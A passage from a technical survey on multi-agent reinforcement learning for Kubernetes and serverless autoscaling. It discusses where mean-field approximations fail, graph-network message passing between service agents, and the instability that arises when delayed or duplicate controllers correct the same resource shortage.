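Recent research treats churn as part of the learning problem. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) explains that permanent arrivals and departures break several assumptions behind credit assignment. The set of agents and the reward function change, and the same action may lead to a different outcome. In SIMPPO, for example, the team reward becomes an average over a different set of serverless functions.

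*Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the critic a short code whenever the group changes. The code records which agents joined or left, along with details such as a newcomer's capability. The critic can then predict a lower return after an untrained agent arrives, instead of attributing the drop to the other agents' latest actions. The agents still act on local observations. SIMPPO's critic has no such input, so it has to infer an arrival from changes in the group's totals and averages.

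New functions bring new work as well as new agents. According to *PLATO* (2026), few learning systems handle both kinds of change together. *PLATO* and *TANDEM* (2026) both do. *TANDEM* builds on a formal model in which agents can enter and leave during an episode. Both papers leave changes in an existing agent's goals or abilities for future work. A software update that greatly increases a function's memory needs would cause a similar problem, because the function's agent would have to learn a different job.

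### The mean-field approximation and where it fails

SIMPPO's group summary draws on mean-field theory, a method from physics for describing large populations by their average behaviour. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the approximation in two steps:

$$Q^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^N) = \frac{1}{N^i}\sum_{k} Q^i(s,a^i,a^k) \approx Q^i(s,a^i,\bar{a}^i)$$

The first step writes agent $i$'s value as an average over its $N^i$ neighbours, considering one neighbour $k$ at a time. The second replaces those neighbours with a single imaginary agent that takes their average action, $\bar{a}^i$, which reduces a problem with any number of agents to one with two.

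Both steps lose information. Considering neighbours one at a time misses cases where a node overloads only when three services grow together, and averaging their actions hides where the growth happens. Suppose 100 services on ten nodes add ten processor cores in total. The average action is 0.1 cores per service, however the growth is distributed. If each node gets one more core of demand, the nodes may all have enough capacity, but if one node gets all ten, it will probably be overloaded.

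The approximation works best with many similar agents that act fairly independently. If each of $N$ services independently adds a replica with probability 0.5, the share that adds one has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. This is 25 percentage points for four services and 5 percentage points for 100, so a large group's behaviour is much easier to predict.

#### Few agents

A summary of the other agents can be accurate even when there are only a few. With two agents, the "average" of the others is just the other agent, so it loses no information. The theory fits small groups less well, because it assumes that no single agent noticeably affects the group. If one of five equal services doubles its allocation, the total rises by 20%, compared with 0.2% if there are 500 services.

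#### One dominant service

A large group of agents can still behave like a small one. If a single service uses 80% of the cluster, its decisions determine how much capacity is left, and adding more small services won't average out its effect. It would make more sense to give the other agents that service's measurements separately from the group average.

Averages can also hide one service that is performing very badly. If nine services have a latency score of 1 and the tenth has 0.5, the average is 0.95, the same as if all ten scored 0.95. SIMPPO's standard deviation is 0.15 in the first case and 0 in the second, but it doesn't show which service has the low score.

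#### Strong links between particular services

A database's agent needs a signal when the front end that calls the database is growing, but one front end's effect on an average over 100 services may be too small to detect. Qiu and colleagues don't model calls between functions explicitly, so a SIMPPO agent can respond only once the extra load affects the measurements it receives, which may be too late to prevent a queue.

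#### Dividing the agents into groups

Grouping similar services and averaging each group separately preserves more detail than a single average over all services. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) shows that the error has two parts, one from treating a finite group as very large and one from differences within each group. Using more groups reduces the error from differences within groups but generally increases the error from treating each group as very large. For example, dividing 100 services into ten groups of ten makes the random variation in each group's average about 3.2 times larger than in the average of all 100.

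Differences between agents are still hard to handle in theory. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) covers only mild differences. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) allows a mix of agent types, but its accuracy result assumes, among other things, that the system's equilibrium changes smoothly as the mix changes. A cluster near full capacity may not meet this condition, because adding one memory-intensive service can push it from normal operation into repeated crashes.

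Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that a mean-field model can be a poor approximation of a finite game even if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the group's behaviour. They also show that, without further assumptions, solving the mean-field model is in a class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Good results like SIMPPO's therefore depend on the cluster and workload, and an operator can't assume they will carry over to every large group.

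### Agents that act at different times

The average action is undefined when some agents don't act. This could easily happen in a cluster where one agent adjusts memory every minute and another adjusts replicas every ten seconds. Using each agent's last action instead would mix current decisions with old ones.

Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, replaces the average action with the share of agents in each situation:

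$$\mu_t(o) = \frac{n_t(o)}{N}$$

Here $n_t(o)$ is the number of agents that observe $o$ at time $t$, and $N$ is the total number of agents. If 70 of 100 services are healthy, 20 are slow and 10 are failing, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whether or not any agent acts. SIMPPO's summary is already partly robust to idle agents, because a function's resource limits stay in place between decisions and an idle agent contributes a change of zero.

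Yang proves that when $N$ agents act at once, an agent can gain at most $C/\sqrt{N}$ by departing from the learned policy, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. Halving this limit takes four times as many agents. The proof assumes that agents are interchangeable, that crowding makes a situation sufficiently less attractive, and that agents don't affect each other too strongly. Chains of services that depend on one another are unlikely to meet the last condition.

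In one test, 100 simulated agents chose among five resources that became less valuable as more agents used them. The learned policy earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent, whether agents chose one at a time or all together. A policy that always took the best immediate reward earned almost as much, 1.107, when agents chose one at a time, but only 0.5 when they all chose together, because they crowded onto the same resource.

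A second test was closer to a computing cluster. Agents repeatedly joined queues for servers, and the most rewarding server slowed to a fifth of its speed once its queue exceeded a small limit. With 50 agents, the learned policy earned 8.29 per agent, 30% more than the short-sighted policy's 6.38. With 150 agents and proportionally larger limits, its advantage shrank to 10%, because a single agent was less likely to push a queue over the limit.

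Both tests used simulated games, and neither changed a service's resources. Yang's policies also take the group's shares as input at run time, so a scaling system would have to collect measurements from every service before each decision. Yang leaves to future work the case where agents estimate the shares from local information.

### Tenants with their own interests

SIMPPO treats customers who share a cluster as one team. With 12 functions, the team gains overall if one function's reward falls by 0.3 and the other 11 each gain 0.03, but the customer who owns the slower function may object. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that SIMPPO doesn't suit clouds where customers manage their own virtual machines, because those customers can't observe each other's measurements.

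In *A Mean-Field Game Approach to Cloud Resource Management with Function Approximation* (NeurIPS 2022), Mao, Qiu and colleagues treat the customers as competitors. Each agent maximises its own function's reward, which has the same form as in SIMPPO but isn't averaged across the team. They aim for an equilibrium in which no agent can do better by changing its policy, given the group's behaviour, and that behaviour is what the agents' policies produce.

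Training alternates small updates to the policy with small updates to the estimate of the group's behaviour. The policy changes faster than the estimate. This applies the earlier idea of different learning speeds to an agent and its group. Older methods fully retrain the policy for each new estimate, which made learning fluctuate sharply in Mao and colleagues' simulations.

The average policy provably approaches the equilibrium at a rate of about $T^{-1/5}$ after $T$ updates, so halving the error takes 32 times as many updates. The method also adds a bonus for random choices, with weight λ, which slightly changes the equilibrium. With three actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and λ at 0.01, the bonus lowers an agent's return by at most 1.1 out of a possible 100. But the proven bound multiplies any estimation error by a factor that grows exponentially as λ shrinks. At λ = 0.01 that factor exceeds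 $10^{21}$, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless the estimates are almost perfect.

The experiments are more encouraging. Mao and colleagues ran 50 functions on 21 worker machines, with agents of several types. The version with neural networks had 14.8% to 29.6% lower 99th-percentile latency than ENSURE and used 29% fewer containers. A simpler version with linear functions, the kind the proof covers, had up to 25.5% lower latency than ENSURE and used up to 24% fewer containers.

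Neither baseline, ENSURE or OpenWhisk's own resource manager, is a learned controller. Mao and colleagues didn't test the same agents with a shared reward, so the results don't show how much performance is lost when each agent maximises its own reward. Their tenants' agents are also rewarded for high utilisation, which real tenants have little incentive to pursue. Serverless customers pay for the time their functions run, so the provider bears most of the cost of unused capacity. A customer who wrote the reward might leave utilisation out and hoard capacity.

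#### Why an equilibrium can waste capacity

Even a perfect equilibrium may be inefficient. In Yang's resource game, an agent's reward is the value of its chosen resource minus the square of the share of agents using it. The three best resources have values of 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Suppose the agents are tenants choosing among three servers with these values:

| | Share on each server | Reward on each server | Average reward |
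|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 62.5% / 37.5% / 0% | 1.11 / 1.11 / 1.00 if used | 1.11 |
| Better division | 45% / 35% / 20% | 1.30 / 1.13 / 0.96 | 1.17 |

At the equilibrium, no tenant wants the third server, because even when empty it gives a lower reward than the other two. Moving some tenants there would raise the average reward by more than 5%. But those tenants would get a reward of 0.96 while others got 1.30, so they would move back. Each tenant considers its own gain from using a faster server and ignores how much it slows the tenants already there.

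A team reward would favour the better division, though agents might not learn to find it. Another option is to charge tenants for the delay they cause. In this game, the right charge is twice the square of the server's share, or 0.405, 0.245 and 0.08 for the three servers. After this charge, tenants earn between 0.88 and 0.89 on every server, so they have almost no reason to move.

*MAS-H2* (2026), which describes a Kubernetes autoscaler whose agents must cooperate fully, proposes something similar as future work. One agent would set a price for resources, and agents for competing business units would bid for them. The result would be efficient only if the price reflected how much each unit slows the others. That requires estimating how the others would have performed without that unit, the same counterfactual that makes difference rewards hard to calculate on a live cluster.

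## Exchanging information and ordering decisions among agents

Most of the coordination described so far happens during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own measurements. When services call one another, an agent can misread those measurements, because a shortage in one service can look like a shortage in another. Agents can avoid this mistake by exchanging information while they run, or by following a plan that one of them makes for all.

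### When the wrong service looks short of capacity

Suppose a shop's front end calls an order service, which calls a database. Customers send 100 requests a second, but the database can process only 40. The front end has ten workers, and each waits for the answer to one request before taking another. Since 40 requests get through each second, each request occupies a worker for 10/40 = 0.25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting.

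An agent that observes only the front end sees every worker busy and a growing queue, so it adds replicas. With 20 workers, each request occupies a worker for 0.5 seconds, and still only 40 requests get through per second. An agent that relies on processor use can make the opposite mistake, because waiting workers often use almost no processor time and the front end seems to have spare capacity.

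In *Agar*, Deshpande, Yadwadkar and Arun (2026) describe a test in which the standard Kubernetes autoscaler mainly scaled the wrong service. The front-end workers used processor time by repeatedly checking for replies while they waited. The autoscaler increased the front end to about 18 replicas but added only one replica of the slow service behind it, and 95th-percentile latency rose to about six seconds. The paper's own autoscaler, which models each service's load separately, added replicas of the slow service and kept that latency below half a second once its models had settled.

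Engineers call this effect backpressure, and a service can cause it without being overloaded. *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite for Cloud and IoT Microservices* (2019) describes a cache that still had capacity, yet requests waiting for it piled up at the web server in front until that server was saturated.

How far backpressure spreads depends on how the services communicate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Analytically-Driven Resource Management for Cloud-Native Microservices*, built chains of five services and cut the last service's processor limit for three minutes. When each service called the next directly, the fourth slowed down most and the effect on the first two was negligible. Chains that passed work through message queues showed no backpressure. So with direct calls, an agent mainly needs to know about the one or two services after its own.

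### How a graph neural network passes messages

A graph neural network can carry that information along the links between services. Each service is a point in the graph, and each link joins two services that call one another. The network works in rounds:

1. Each agent turns its measurements, such as queue length and processor use, into a list of numbers called features.
2. It sends a message based on those features to every linked service.
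3. Each agent combines the messages it receives, for example by averaging them.
4. A small neural network turns the combined message and the agent's own features into new features, which the agent sends in the next round.

Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, give the general formula:

$$h_i^{(k)} = \psi\Big(h_i^{(k-1)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \phi\big(h_i^{(k-1)}, h_j^{(k-1)}, e_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

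Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is service $i$'s list of features after round $k$, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of services linked to it, and $e_{ji}$ describes the link between services $j$ and $i$, perhaps by its number of calls per second. The function φ computes the messages, ⊕ combines them, and ψ produces the new features. Training usually adjusts φ and ψ together with the policy.

In the shop example, suppose the only feature is 1 for a service at its processor limit and 0 for any other. In each round, every service replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values:

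| | Front end | Order service | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one round | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| After two rounds | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The database's trouble reaches the front end only in the second round, because information travels one link per round. After $k$ rounds, an agent has information from services up to $k$ links away. The signal also gets weaker, and with many more rounds all three values would approach 0.29, so no agent could identify which service was at its limit. Real networks reduce this problem by learning how much weight to give each neighbour, or by also giving the policy the agent's original measurements.

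SIMPPO's group averages reach every agent at once, but a front end's agent can't use them to identify its own database as the service with the problem. A graph network can provide that information. It applies the same functions φ and ψ to every service, so adding a service doesn't change the network's shape, but the trained policy may not work well on the changed graph.

An operator can also use the graph network only in the critic, and then the trained agents exchange nothing. If the agents communicate at run time, they can send messages directly to their neighbours or through a central program that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues call a proxy. Direct messages need a new exchange for each round, whereas a proxy needs only one exchange because it computes all the rounds itself. However, every agent must have a reliable connection to the proxy.

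### Graph-based agents in networks and clusters

Graph networks are common in autoscaling research, but according to *HGraphScale* (2025), earlier systems used them to predict load or latency and chose the scaling action with a separate method. Three newer systems use the network's structure in multi-agent learning. *Adaptive SDN Autoscaling via Generalizable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with EAGLE* (Monaco, Sacco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scales a communications network by switching devices on and off. *Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Resource Allocation in Cloud-Native Stream Processing* (Awine and Liu) presents TAMARL, which manages programs that analyse data as it arrives. *Collaborative Evolution of Intelligent Agents in Large-Scale Microservice Systems* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each microservice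 its own agent.

| | EAGLE | TAMARL | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent controls | Which switches are on in one part of the network | Which tasks a node accepts, and their processor shares | One service; actions not specified |
| Use of the graph | Fixed summary of each part's traffic | Graph network in the training critic | Graph network in every agent |
| Exchange at run time | Summaries and actions | None in the policy's design | Features of neighbouring services |
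| Test system | Emulator and a shared physical testbed | Cluster of 16 nodes | Simulator |
| Unseen topologies | Five | None | None |

#### EAGLE

Switching off a network device saves power but removes routes that traffic may need. Every five seconds, each EAGLE controller measures the load on its own links and uses a fixed mathematical procedure to condense it into four numbers. EAGLE therefore has no trained graph network and no rounds of messages. The controllers send one another these numbers and their latest actions, so with three controllers, each policy receives the same 12 numbers. The reward is throughput minus half the power consumption, both scaled to between 0 and 1.

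Compared with a network that never adapts, EAGLE shortened data transfers by up to 40% and used up to 15% less power. Monaco and colleagues also compared it with two single-agent learners, two multi-agent learners and a rule that reduces carbon emissions. Their efficiency score is each system's speed gain, as a fraction of the largest gain any system achieved, divided by the share of power it still used. A system with the largest gain and a 15% power saving would score 1/0.85 = 1.18. On the network used for training, EAGLE never scored below 0.87 and had the best balance of speed and power.

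The most informative tests ran EAGLE, without retraining, on networks it had not seen. It scored above 1 on the two emulated networks most like the original network. On two others, one of them a large real-world topology, it did about as well as CollaQ, a multi-agent method that Monaco and colleagues had retrained for each network. It also matched retrained competitors on another unseen network, in a testbed where other users' traffic shared the physical links.

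A fixed-length input helps a policy transfer, but the policy also has to output an on-or-off choice for every switch. Monaco and colleagues don't explain how the trained model produces the additional choices a larger network needs. They also didn't test EAGLE's agents without the exchange of summaries. The agents in one competitor, Mystique, work independently, but Mystique also uses a different reward and different inputs, so its lower scores can't be attributed to the lack of communication alone.

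#### TAMARL

TAMARL's agents observe their own node's load, the growth of its queues, and each waiting task's position in the chain of processing steps. The graph network is in the critic, and the policies are ordinary neural networks that take local measurements. Awine and Liu say the agents communicate their load to the group, but the policies they describe have no input for such messages. TAMARL is therefore mainly an example of centralised training, with some information about the graph included in each agent's observations.

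They ran it on Kubernetes with Apache Flink, an open-source system for processing data streams, using artificial workloads modelled on records from Alibaba's cloud:

| Scheduler | Average latency | 99th-percentile latency | SLA violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 452.4 ms | 890.1 ms | 12.4% |
| Least-loaded node | 398.2 ms | 712.5 ms | 8.2% |
| Single PPO agent | 312.5 ms | 540.2 ms | 4.5% |
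| TAMARL | 215.8 ms | 320.5 ms | 1.2% |

Awine and Liu report a cut of up to 68% in 99th-percentile latency, but the largest cut these figures support is 64%, relative to round robin, which assigns tasks to nodes in turn. The cut is 41% relative to the single PPO agent. That agent had no information about the chain of tasks, so its result doesn't show how well a single controller with that information would do.

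TAMARL's throughput fell from 14,500 requests a second to 11,200 without the information about the graph, and to 9,800 without cooperation between agents. Both seem to matter, though Awine and Liu don't say what the agents without cooperation were trained to do. They also don't say what happens if two nodes accept the same task or every node refuses it. AGMARL-DKS, the scheduler with one agent per node, avoids that problem because a central rule picks a single node.

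#### A graph network over services

The framework by Li and colleagues comes closest to the shop example, because each agent's graph network takes in features from the services linked to the agent's own service. During training, a central value function scores the agents' joint actions. Another procedure, borrowed from evolutionary game theory, makes a strategy more common when it does better than average.

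Their system scored 0.912 for "coordination efficiency" and 0.877 for "adaptation", compared with 0.844 and 0.789 for the best of three other multi-agent methods. But they define neither score and don't say whether an agent changes replicas, processor limits or something else, so the results are too vague to support a claim about resource scaling. They also credit the graph network and the evolutionary procedure without testing the system with either one removed. As the number of agents grew from 10 to 120, the quality of the joint policy peaked at 80 and then fell slightly, which they attribute to redundancy and coordination bottlenecks.

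EAGLE provides the strongest evidence of the three for communication at run time, although it scales network devices and has no graph neural network.

### MAS-H²: one plan for containers and nodes

Agents can work in a hierarchy instead of exchanging information as equals. A planner gives the other agents compatible instructions, so they don't need to predict each other's actions.

In *MAS-H²*, Hamzeh and Vahdatian (2026) built a three-level autoscaler for Kubernetes to address a gap between two standard tools. The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler adds replicas without checking whether the nodes have room for them. The Cluster Autoscaler adds a node only after a new replica has failed to fit, so the replica has to wait while the node starts.

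| Level | Decision | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic agent | Save money or favour performance | Reads a setting chosen by the operator |
| Workload planning agent | Number of replicas | Forecasts processor demand and divides it by each replica's reservation |
| Node planning agent | Number of nodes | Packs all the planned containers into as few nodes as it can |
| Execution agents | None of their own | Send the changes to Kubernetes and the cloud provider |

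None of these levels uses reinforcement learning. The forecast comes from Prophet, a statistical model fitted to past measurements, and the rest is rules and optimisation. Hamzeh and Vahdatian suggest reinforcement learning for the strategic agent as future work. The "agents" run one after another in a single program, so the system is a central controller divided into parts. Its results are evidence about planning and ordering decisions, but can't be credited to multi-agent learning.

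The strategic agent sets the machine type and a minimum number of replicas. If the forecast peak is 6 processor cores and each replica reserves 1.2, the workload planner requests five replicas, or the minimum if that is higher. If each node has 2 free cores, it has room for only one replica, so the node planner requests five nodes, even though three would have enough cores in total. Because one plan covers both the replica and node counts, the program can request the nodes before it adds the replicas.

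Hamzeh and Vahdatian tested this on Google's managed Kubernetes service with a single web server. Under a load that rose and fell every four minutes, MAS-H² used eight replicas and kept processor use below 40%. The standard autoscaler used at most three replicas, which ran at over 80%. But its target was 80%, so this was roughly the expected result. With a target of 40%, the standard formula would have scaled three replicas at 80% up to six.

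In a simulated flash sale, MAS-H² ran four replicas at 15% processor use, while the standard autoscaler ran one at 35%. Hamzeh and Vahdatian call the single replica under-provisioned, but 35% is well below the autoscaler's target and doesn't by itself indicate a shortage. Lower processor use doesn't necessarily mean faster responses, and running extra replicas to achieve it costs more.

They also praise MAS-H² for removing replicas promptly after each peak. But it waits 300 seconds between decisions, so it could have made only two or three during the 13-minute test in which load rose and fell every four minutes. It could hardly have followed each cycle.

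The most convincing result came when the setting switched from saving money to performance during the tests. MAS-H² started faster nodes, moved the web server to them and only then removed the old ones, with no downtime. The standard tools could not act on such a change. Even with MAS-H² ordering the steps, some replicas had to wait for their nodes to start. Hamzeh and Vahdatian regard this wait as a sign of forward planning, but a planner that allowed for start-up time could have requested the nodes earlier.

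### The costs of coordinating at run time

#### Late and outdated messages

A message describes the sender's situation when it was sent, which may have changed by the time another agent uses it. Each extra round of messages adds to the delay. If each exchange takes one decision step, and information about the database reaches the shop's front end after two exchanges, that information is two steps old. The delay matters less when agents make decisions less often. Two seconds is two steps for MARLISE's agents, which act every second, but only a fraction of the standard autoscaler's 15-second interval.

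*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls imperfect communication important but little studied. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) study one form of it, late messages, in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*. They define a late message's gain as how much better the agent expects to do with it than with no message, and its cost as how far it shifts the agent's action probabilities from those an up-to-date message would have produced. An agent requests messages from a teammate only if the predicted gain is greater than the weighted cost.

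Their agents also put a forecast of their own next observations into each message, so that it is less out of date when it arrives. Gao and colleagues tested the method on navigation, pursuit and StarCraft tasks with delays of one to five steps. On one StarCraft map, it won 92% of battles under the easiest pattern of delays and 73% under the hardest, compared with 66% and 45% for the best competing method. In the navigation task, removing the forecast hurt performance more than removing any other part. In the pursuit task, the best forecast covered five steps, the same as the longest delay. Forecasting ten steps ahead was worse, probably because errors built up. A database's agent could similarly send the load it expects to have when the message arrives.

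Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on the return that an agent loses through delay:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_t}\Big]$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\Delta_t$ measures the difference between the action probabilities with a timely and a late message. The limit is correct but very loose. With $R_{\max} = 1$, γ = 0.99 and a constant $\Delta_t$ of 0.02, it allows a loss of 2,000, although no two policies' returns can differ by more than 200.

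The service dependency graph can also be out of date. *Autothrottle* (2022) warns that keeping the graph current can be impractical, because developers keep changing the dependencies and often run several versions of a service at once. If the graph lacks a new link, agents send no messages along that link and so miss the dependency.

Tests rarely cover such conditions. Of the graph-based methods that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues compared, only one had been tested with lost messages, only one with limited bandwidth, and none with more than 60 agents.

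#### A coordinator that fails

When agents rely on a proxy or planner, its failure can affect all of them. If MAS-H²'s program stopped, the existing containers would keep running, but nothing would adjust their number when the load changed. EAGLE has no single coordinator, and when one controller fails, the others take over its switches. When Monaco and colleagues tested this, the efficiency score stayed above 0.9. Agents that depend on a coordinator need a fallback, such as a threshold rule or a policy trained with some messages missing.

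#### Learning under a moving target

When several levels of a hierarchy learn at once, an upper agent can also keep avoiding a choice that failed only because the lower agent was still poorly trained. Suppose the upper agent chooses a target for processor use, and the lower agent learns to meet it by adding replicas. Early in training, the lower agent reacts too slowly to surges, so a 60% target earns a team reward of −2 and a safer 40% target earns 3. The upper agent learns to choose 40%. Once the lower agent has improved, 60% would earn 8 and 40% only 4, but the upper agent now rarely tries 60% and may never learn that it has become the better target.

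If the lower agent can't observe its target, changes to that target are another source of non-stationarity for it. Including the target in its observation fixes this if training covers the whole range of targets. The upper agent still faces non-stationarity, because the value of each target depends on how well the lower agent currently meets it. Letting the lower agent learn much faster than the upper agent helps, as does training one level at a time.

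Letting only one level learn is simpler. According to Deshpande and colleagues, Autothrottle divides the services into two groups and tunes one target per group to guide each service's processor allocation. The earlier system in which a PPO agent sets the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler's target has a similar structure. The rule below the agent never changes, so the agent doesn't have to keep relearning the effects of its targets.

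### Preventing backpressure instead

Agents have less information to exchange if no service gets busy enough to slow the services that call it. Zhang and colleagues find the maximum safe processor use for each service by placing a program in front of it that only forwards requests. They raise the service's processor limit step by step until the forwarding program's response time stops improving, and record the service's processor use just before that point. For two services in a social-network application, the maximum safe processor use was 46.2% and 60.0%.

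Below these limits, each service's response time depends almost entirely on its own resources, so a resource manager can treat the services separately. With 50 services, it models 50 relationships instead of up to 2,500. However, a service held to 46.2% processor use leaves more than half of its allocation unused, and the limits must be measured again when developers change a service. Where this is acceptable, local agents with a cap on processor use may avoid the front end's mistake without exchanging messages.

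## Failures after training: delay, double correction and unfamiliar conditions

Scaling agents often run with fixed policies. *Agentic-Kube* (2026), for example, describes a scheduler whose agents train offline with QMIX before their networks are packaged in a container image and installed on live clusters. Fixing the policies prevents the cycles that learning causes, but the agents can still fail. Several may correct the same shortage, and any of them may respond to old measurements or face conditions that training didn't include.

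### Two agents correcting one error

Let $e(t)$ be the number of processor cores a service lacks at step $t$, where a negative number means it has too many. Each of $n$ agents observes this error and corrects a fraction $k$ of it. With up-to-date measurements, the error at the next step is

$$e(t+1) = (1-nk)\,e(t)$$

The error shrinks if $nk$ is between 0 and 2. Above 1 the agents overshoot, but by less each time. If the measurements are one step old, the equation becomes

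$$e(t+1) = e(t) - nk\,e(t-1)$$

and the error shrinks only if $nk$ is between 0 and 1. This limit comes from trying the solution $e(t) = z^t$, which gives $z^2 - z + nk = 0$. Once $nk$ exceeds 1/4, both roots are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{nk}$, so the error grows if $nk$ is greater than 1.

The table shows what happens when a service suddenly lacks 10 cores and each agent corrects 60% of the error it observes:

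| Step | One agent, no delay | Two agents, no delay | One agent, delay | Two agents, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −2 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 19.1 |

With the delay, two agents do nothing at first because their measurements were taken before the shortage. Each then adds 6 cores, which leaves the service with 2 too many. At the next step, their measurements still show a shortage of 10, so they add another 12 cores between them. The swings grow by about 10% per step on average.

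One agent is stable with or without the delay, and two agents are stable without it. Testing each agent alone, or both in a simulator without the delay, would miss the instability that occurs when both agents act with the delay. With a one-step delay, each of $n$ agents must correct a fraction $k$ of a shared error that is less than $1/n$, so $nk$ must be below 1. A two-step delay lowers this limit to about 0.62, which leaves even the single agent barely stable.

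These equations are a linear illustration and don't predict how a particular cluster will behave. Real controllers add whole replicas, response times climb steeply near full load, and limits on the number of replicas stop the swings from growing forever. A learned policy may also correct different fractions of different errors.

Delay can still cause large swings under more realistic conditions, even with one controller. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) gave simulated scaling controllers measurements that were 10 seconds old. A plain threshold rule swung between its minimum and maximum number of replicas, and load repeatedly reached about three times what the service could handle. The rule worked with delays of up to two seconds but failed at five. A controller that followed the Kubernetes specification, including its tolerance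 and its wait before scaling down, kept the replica count within a narrow range despite the 10-second delay.

### Sources of delay in Kubernetes

A new replica does no work until it has started, and by then the Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler may have checked its metrics again. To avoid repeatedly adding replicas for the same shortage, the autoscaler counts replicas that are still starting as using no processor time when it calculates whether to scale up.

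For example, if four replicas are running at 90% of their reservations and the target is 60%, the autoscaler requests two more. If the new replicas are still starting at the next check, average use is (4 × 90 + 2 × 0)/6 = 60%, so the autoscaler requests no more. If it left the new replicas out of the average but included them in the replica count, it would scale up to 6 × 90/60 = 9 replicas.

A learned replica agent can avoid repeated orders in the same way if its inputs include the number of replicas still starting. Its inputs must also include other agents' unfinished actions. For example, a pending increase in the processor reservation will relieve the same shortage but isn't included in the count of starting replicas.

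Vertical changes can also be late, although resizing running containers is now a stable feature. In version 1.36, Kubernetes (2026) moved a newer feature, resizing a budget shared by all of a pod's containers, to beta and switched it on by default. The Vertical Pod Autoscaler has a mode that tries to resize a pod in place and replaces it if that fails. This mode became generally available in the autoscaler's version 1.6.0, according to *in place resource updates*, documentation from Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters. A newer mode that never replaces the pod is still in alpha.

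If a node is full, Kubernetes defers the resize and retries it later, starting with higher-priority pods. It records the desired and actual resources separately, so an agent that observes only the desired amount will treat a deferred resize as finished. When response times fail to improve, the agent may request more, and the combined increase then arrives at once when space becomes free. The agent should observe the actual amount as well.

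### Horizontal and vertical scaling on the same metric

The Vertical Pod Autoscaler's documentation advises against using it with the horizontal autoscaler on the same processor or memory metric. According to its *Known limitations* page, one autoscaler can use memory and the other processor use, or the horizontal autoscaler can use a custom metric such as queue length. Microsoft's *vertical pod autoscaler* page gives similar advice for Azure. The *Known limitations* page also states that every vertical update recreates the pod, but this is no longer true because pods can now be resized in place. In-place resizing doesn't remove the conflict between the metrics, and it may speed up the interaction between the autoscalers.

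The conflict arises because the horizontal autoscaler measures processor use as a percentage of the reservation. When a vertical scaler raises the reservation, the percentage falls even if traffic hasn't changed. In the earlier example of four replicas at 90%, two agents that both aimed for 60% overshot to 40%. If both then respond to that reading, they cut six replicas to four and restore the original reservations, which brings utilisation back to 90%.

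The cycle fits the calculation above. On a logarithmic scale, each agent corrects the whole error, so $nk = 2$, which is the limit of stability even without delay. The horizontal autoscaler's five-minute wait before removing replicas would slow the cycle and could make it asymmetric, but both agents would still correct the same error.

The standard vertical and horizontal autoscalers can also interact so that the number of replicas keeps rising. The vertical autoscaler sets memory reservations about 15% above typical high use, so steady use would be about 87% of the reservation. A horizontal autoscaler with a 60% memory target would then increase four replicas to six. If memory use divided evenly among the six, the vertical autoscaler would eventually shrink the reservations and utilisation would return to 87%. The horizontal autoscaler would then scale to nine replicas, then 14, and continue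 until it reached its maximum. This would happen slowly, because the vertical autoscaler uses eight days of history.

Google's documentation for its managed Kubernetes service recommends that operators who want both horizontal and vertical scaling use multidimensional Pod autoscaling, which combines the two, or custom metrics. It also recommends horizontal scaling for sudden surges and vertical scaling for steady needs, and Gardener's *shoot pod autoscaling best practices* makes the same division. Learned agents could divide the work similarly, with a replica agent responding to queue length within seconds and a memory agent adjusting reservations over days. Using separate metrics would prevent double correction, but the agents could still conflict because they would draw on the same nodes.

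### When the cluster differs from the simulator

Most agents train in a simulator because mistakes on a live cluster are expensive. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the differences between simulation and deployment into four kinds. Each has a counterpart in scaling:

| Difference | Example in a cluster |
|---|---|
| Observation | The simulator supplies current response times, but the cluster reports them 20 seconds late |
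| Action | The simulator grants every resize, but a full node defers some |
| Transition | Simulated replicas don't slow each other down, but real ones compete for a disk |
| Reward | The simulator charges for each replica, but the cloud provider charges for whole nodes |

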